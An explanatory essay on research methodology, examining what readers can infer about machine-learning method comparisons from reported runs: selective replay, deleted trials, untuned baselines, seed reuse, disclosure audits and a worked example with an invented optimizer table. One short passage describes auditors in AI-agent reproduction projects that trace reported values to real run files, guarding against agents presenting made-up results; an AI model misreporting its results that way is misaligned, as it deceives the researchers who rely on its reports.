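Registration could also support selective replay, which requires that the results did not influence the agent's prompt. A researcher can show this by registering the prompt before she gets the data. If she already had the data, she could have secretly tested ten prompts and registered the one whose results she preferred. The log of that prompt's session would be complete and accurate but would omit the other nine prompts. The model provider might have a record of them.

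## What a reader can infer from the runs a paper shows

Readers can separate the part of a paper's claim that its runs support from the part that depends on runs nobody made or kept, even though most readers can't rerun the search or find out what an author deleted.

### One good run and many bad ones

"Method A reaches 94% on this task under these settings" is an existence claim, and one run supports it if other people can repeat that run. With 10,000 test images, the 94% is still uncertain by about half a point either way as an estimate of accuracy on new images of the same kind.

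"A is better than B" claims much more. Write $s_A(\lambda)$ for A's average score over seeds at setting $\lambda$, and $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$ for the settings that each method allows. If the claim compares the two methods at their best, it means that for some score $x$,

$$\exists \lambda \in \Lambda_A:\; s_A(\lambda) \ge x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall \lambda \in \Lambda_B:\; s_B(\lambda) < x.$$

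The left half is an existence claim. The right half is the claim that no setting of B, tried or untried, can reach $x$. A single setting at which B repeatably scores $x$ refutes it. Any number of bad runs of B would still not prove it, because an untried setting might reach $x$.

Bad runs limit how common good settings can be. If $K$ random trials of B all score below $x$, a reader can be 95% confident that at most a fraction $1 - 0.05^{1/K}$ of draws from the same distribution would reach $x$. For 50 trials, that fraction is 5.8%. Rarer good settings could still go unseen. If 1% of draws would reach $x$, 50 trials would miss all of them about 61% of the time. The bound also doesn't cover settings outside the search range.

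Establishing that B cannot reach $x$ requires either a mathematical proof, like the one in the 2017 study of adaptive optimizers for one constructed problem, or running every setting on a finite list and limiting the claim to that list. Sampling can support a claim such as "A beats B when each gets 20 random trials from these ranges", but few papers word their conclusions that way.

Even the existence claim gets weaker if the authors picked the run by its test score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks to measure the effect. In each search of 30 random settings, they picked one winner by validation score and another by test score. The winner picked by test score always has a test score at least as high as the other's, but its advantage was often small compared with the variation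 from splitting the data differently. The ranking of models hardly changed when the researchers treated every model the same way.

Choosing the best run by test score for only one method would still favor that method, and luck could raise the best score more in a search of thousands of settings than in a search of 30. A reader should therefore check which data was used to choose each winning run. The label in the code may be misleading. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the validation data is labeled "test" in the published code for DeiT, BEiT and MAE, three well-known image models.

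### From a best score to a complete log

What a reader may conclude about A and B depends on how much of the two searches the authors disclose.

| What the paper gives | What a reader may conclude | Steering that remains possible | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores only | The authors say that some run of each method reached its score | Every kind, including invented numbers | Other people's scores for the same methods |
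| Winning settings too | Anyone with the code and data can test whether each method reaches its score | A poor search for B | A better run of B |
| Search ranges and trial counts too | The authors say that A beat B under these two searches | Choosing ranges after seeing results, or repeating a search | New searches with wider ranges or finer grids |
| The full log | A beat B in the trials shown | Deleting trials or whole searches | A record that the authors don't control |
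| The full log, with evidence that nothing is missing | A beat B in all the trials that the record covers | Convenient ranges, and runs made outside the record | New searches, as above |

A test score on its own is hard to use, even when it is reported honestly. *Show Your Work* gives the example of GLUE, a set of language tests with a public leaderboard. The top models' test scores can differ by about a tenth of a percent, while the gap between one model's validation and test scores can be one percent or more. A researcher who rebuilds a model from the leaderboard therefore can't tell whether the new version matches the original without using up a test submission.

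A reader can use the winning settings to rerun B, and can sometimes tell from them that nobody tuned it. One warning sign is a single learning rate for every method. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRA with nine newer variants. LoRA fine-tunes a language model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. In one experiment, the best learning rates for LoRA and a variant called PiSSA differed by a factor of ten, so any shared value would have been wrong for at least one of them. When each method was tuned separately, all ten finished within 0.84 percentage points of each other in that experiment, and within 1 to 2% across the study.

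A reader can learn from search ranges and trial counts where B's search stopped, but not how the authors chose those ranges. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* gives an unusually open account of that choice. The researchers first ran trials over a large space to choose each final range, found that they had chosen some ranges poorly, and ran more trials. They published the early ranges as well as the final ones. They also say that the effort behind a search space "cannot easily be quantified", because prior experience informed their first guesses.

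A reader with a full log can re-rank the methods by another metric, estimate what a shorter search would have found, and count failed runs. The published log of the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiment allowed all three and showed that a third of the heavy-ball runs had learned nothing.

A log also lets someone check that the numbers came from real runs. Two recent projects on whether AI agents can reproduce papers use auditors for this. In *ReproBridge* (2026), the auditor traces each reported value to the output file, the record of the run and the script that produced it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the result counts as uncertain but still stands. *RECLAIM* (2026) warns its agents that "absence of evidence is failure". This stricter rule suits a reader who suspects that results were made up, but an auditor can still trace only the runs that somebody kept.

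### Why deleted runs leave no trace

In a grid or random search, each trial's result depends only on its own settings, seed, code and data. If someone runs 25 trials and deletes five, the remaining results are the same as if they had run only those 20, so no analysis of those results can show whether any trials were deleted.

Careless deletion can still show. A grid may lack one combination, the trial numbers may skip, or a published seed may generate settings that don't appear in the log. Deletion is easier to detect in Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose each new setting. If someone deletes a bad trial from the middle, a reader who replays the search will get different settings from those in the log. But an author can avoid these clues by deleting a whole search and publishing another. In the invented comparison of A and B, the cheat removed every trial of B above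 a certain learning rate, which left a grid of five values with no gaps.

Evidence that no runs are missing has to come from outside the log. An author could register the search ranges, number of trials and random seed before starting, use a service that records every run when it begins, or let a third party do the tuning. None of these covers all the computing an author might use, so the author could still try settings on another machine first.

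Xin's study of weight decay in Muon shows how a plan and a full set of results help a reader. Xin describes a preregistered sequence of stages, with 6 runs in the first and 39 in the second, and released summaries of all 81 completed runs. Xin also reports planning a larger model but not training it. Xin had set a threshold of 0.002 bits per byte for an advantage to matter in practice. The measured advantage at the smallest size was 0.0026, with a 95% interval from 0.0018 to 0.0034. Because the interval extends below the threshold, Xin calls the advantage consistent but not large. Without a threshold fixed beforehand, an author could easily have presented the same numbers as a clear win.

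Requiring a complete record wouldn't stop the demon that Cooper and colleagues describe, which could register the narrow CIFAR-10 search, run it once and report every trial.

### What more seeds can show

Suppose the authors retrain the winning versions of A and B ten times each. A averages 94.1% and B averages 93.2%, both with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The standard error of the difference is

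$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{10} + \frac{0.2^2}{10}} \approx 0.09,$$

so the gap is about ten standard errors wide. This is overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis that $s_A(\hat\lambda_A) = s_B(\hat\lambda_B)$, where $\hat\lambda_A$ and $\hat\lambda_B$ are the two winning settings. B's score at any other setting appears neither in the hypothesis nor in the data. With 1,000 seeds each, the standard error would fall to 0.009, and the reader would know no more than before about how B does at a higher learning rate.

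Repeated runs are still useful for the existence claim if they use seeds that weren't used for tuning. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, studied programs that learn by trial and error, such as those that play games. They found that which settings look best can depend strongly on the seed used for tuning. They recommend tuning on several seeds and reporting results on different ones. If a paper reports results on the same seeds it tuned on, its score may be partly luck that wouldn't carry over to new seeds.

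### How much papers disclose

Few papers report more than the winning settings. *Show Your Work* sampled 50 language-processing papers from 2018, and most left out trial counts and search bounds. Only 30% linked to code, 24% gave validation scores and 14% described their search method. None reported everything on the checklist proposed in *Show Your Work*.

Researchers say they tune more than their papers reveal. In *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked researchers with papers at two leading conferences how they ran their experiments, and got response rates of 35.6% and 48.6%. Among those whose papers had experiments, the vast majority had tuned their hyperparameters, and most had also tuned their baselines, typically about four of them. Almost half of those who tuned did it by hand, and most of the rest used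 grid search.

Authors who answered the survey typically tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 training runs, and they may have been more careful than those who didn't answer. A grid over four hyperparameters takes 81 runs to cover just three values of each. So "we tuned the baselines" may be true and still be very weak evidence that they were tuned well.

Tuning practice looks worse in researchers' code than in the survey. *Exploring Hyperparameter Usage and Tuning in Machine Learning Research* (Simon, Kolyada and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 2,000 code repositories and their associated papers. It found that most of the available hyperparameters were left at their defaults, and that those researchers had changed were set to constant values. It also found a big difference between the tuning that researchers did and what they reported about it. A constant in the code leaves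 the reader with no record of a search, though an author may have searched by hand and saved only the best value.

Reporting is no better in other fields that use machine learning. Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Hyperparameters in Machine Learning Models and How to Tune Them*, checked 64 political-science papers published between 2016 and 2021. They found that 56% didn't give the hyperparameter values and 77% didn't explain how those values were tuned.

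More recent audits show the same gaps. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers that proposed improvements to LoRA, most from major conferences and journals of the previous three years. In 46 (72%), the results came from a fixed learning rate. Only one paper considered learning rate, batch size and rank (the size of the added matrices) together. Many that did tune gave only the best result, so a reader can't tell whether the search reached each method's good settings.

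Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, randomly sampled 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Only 19% linked to their analysis code. Of the 83 papers that repeated their measurements, 32 showed how much the results varied. Of the 46 that used significance tests, 18 did not correct for running several. The median number of tests was 24. If 24 tests are independent and there are no real effects, at least one will be significant at the 5% level 71% of the time.

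An untuned baseline doesn't always explain a new method's gain. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reproduced baselines from 20 scientific benchmarks and set AI agents to improve on them. The original papers had used a hyperparameter search for seven of the baselines, tuned three others on validation data, and used fixed settings for the remaining ten. When the agents could only tune hyperparameters, they achieved a small fraction of the gain they made when they could also change the model or the training method. They could tune only the hyperparameters that the reproduced code exposed, so a wider search might have achieved more.

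Conferences now ask authors for some of the missing information. *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) includes a completed checklist, in which the authors answered "yes" to an item on whether the paper states the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter and the rule for choosing among them. The item doesn't cover baselines separately, so an author who described only the new method's search could also answer "yes". The AutoML conference's checklist, which *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) reproduces, does include an item on whether all the compared methods had the same evaluation protocol and resources.

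### Four checks on an invented table

Suppose a paper introduces an optimizer called Q and concludes that it outperforms three standard ones on an image task with 10,000 test images. All the numbers are made up, and the reader looked up the last row.

| | Q (new) | Adam | Heavy ball | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rates searched | 0.0001 to 0.1 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 |
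| Best learning rate | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Also tuned | momentum, weight decay | nothing | momentum, from 0 to 0.99 | nothing |
| Trials | 60 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Test accuracy | 94.6% | 93.6% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| Best published accuracy, same network and data | none | 93.7% | 94.5% | 93.5% |

**Is the best value at the edge of its range?** Heavy ball did best at the highest learning rate tried, so a higher one might do better. The other three did best inside their ranges. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* confirmed that the best values were inside the range for every optimizer in every experiment, and Xin extended the grid for the smallest model wherever the fitted best value fell on its edge. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which proposes a method for training language models to reason, used a similar check to defend its comparison. For two of its baselines,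 it tested the learning rate it had used, 0.000001, against two lower and three higher ones, and found that 0.000001 was the best or tied for best.

If the best value tried is inside the search range, a reader can infer only that the range was wide enough for that hyperparameter, with everything else as it was. *Frontier Learning* held all the other hyperparameters fixed and used one seed. The 2017 study of adaptive optimizers would also have passed this check, yet tuning $\epsilon$ changed its result. A better value may also lie between the points of a coarse grid, as in the WikiText-2 example.

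**Does a general method score worse than its special case?** SGD is heavy ball with momentum set to zero, so the SGD run that scored 93.4% is also a run of heavy ball. A reader can therefore tell from the scores alone that heavy ball can do at least 1.1 points better than the table shows. The authors' search for heavy ball couldn't find that setting because it stopped at a learning rate of 0.1, and SGD needed 0.3. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* advises readers to be skeptical of any comparison in which an optimizer does worse than one of its special cases.

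Many pairs of methods aren't related in this way, and a reader can't tell from the table whether Q includes any of the others. Passing the check is weak evidence of good tuning. Adam can imitate both heavy ball and SGD, and it passes here because the table's heavy-ball score is so poor. A general method has more settings to get right and can lose in a short search even when the comparison is honest, so failing the check is a sign of too little tuning rather than cheating.

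**Does the baseline match its best known score?** Someone has reached 94.5% with heavy ball on the same network and data. Against that score, Q's lead shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.1, which is too small to detect with 10,000 test images. Adam's 93.6% is close to its published best, but that published score is probably weak too, because if Adam can imitate heavy ball, it should also be able to reach 94.5%. This check can't reveal a weak baseline when a whole field shares it, as researchers did for five years on MovieLens 10M.

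The scores also have to be comparable. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* reports 77.1% on ImageNet, below a published 77.6%, but the higher score came from a method that learned how to alter the training images, so it wasn't a fair target for an optimizer. The best of many published scores may also be slightly too high because it was selected for being the highest.

Q got five times as many trials as each of its rivals. If every method's scores were normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of half a point, the extra trials alone would give Q an average lead of about 0.35 points. Q's actual lead over Adam was larger, at one point, but its search also covered weight decay and momentum, and Adam might have gained just as much from tuning them.

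Neither equal trial counts nor equal ranges guarantee equal searches. Eimer and colleagues recommend a checklist that covers whether algorithms that share a hyperparameter had the same range for it and, if not, why. The explanation is essential because a shared range can handicap one algorithm. Nesterov momentum, for example, tolerates higher momentum values than heavy ball does.

After these checks, the reader can accept that Q reached 94.6% in the authors' runs, and that it beat Adam with $\epsilon$ at its default in a search five times as long. The claim about heavy ball has no support. The test that takes the least compute is to train heavy ball once, in the authors' code, at the settings behind the published 94.5%. If it reaches that score, Q's lead over heavy ball is a tenth of a point. If it doesn't, the reader has ruled out only that setting.
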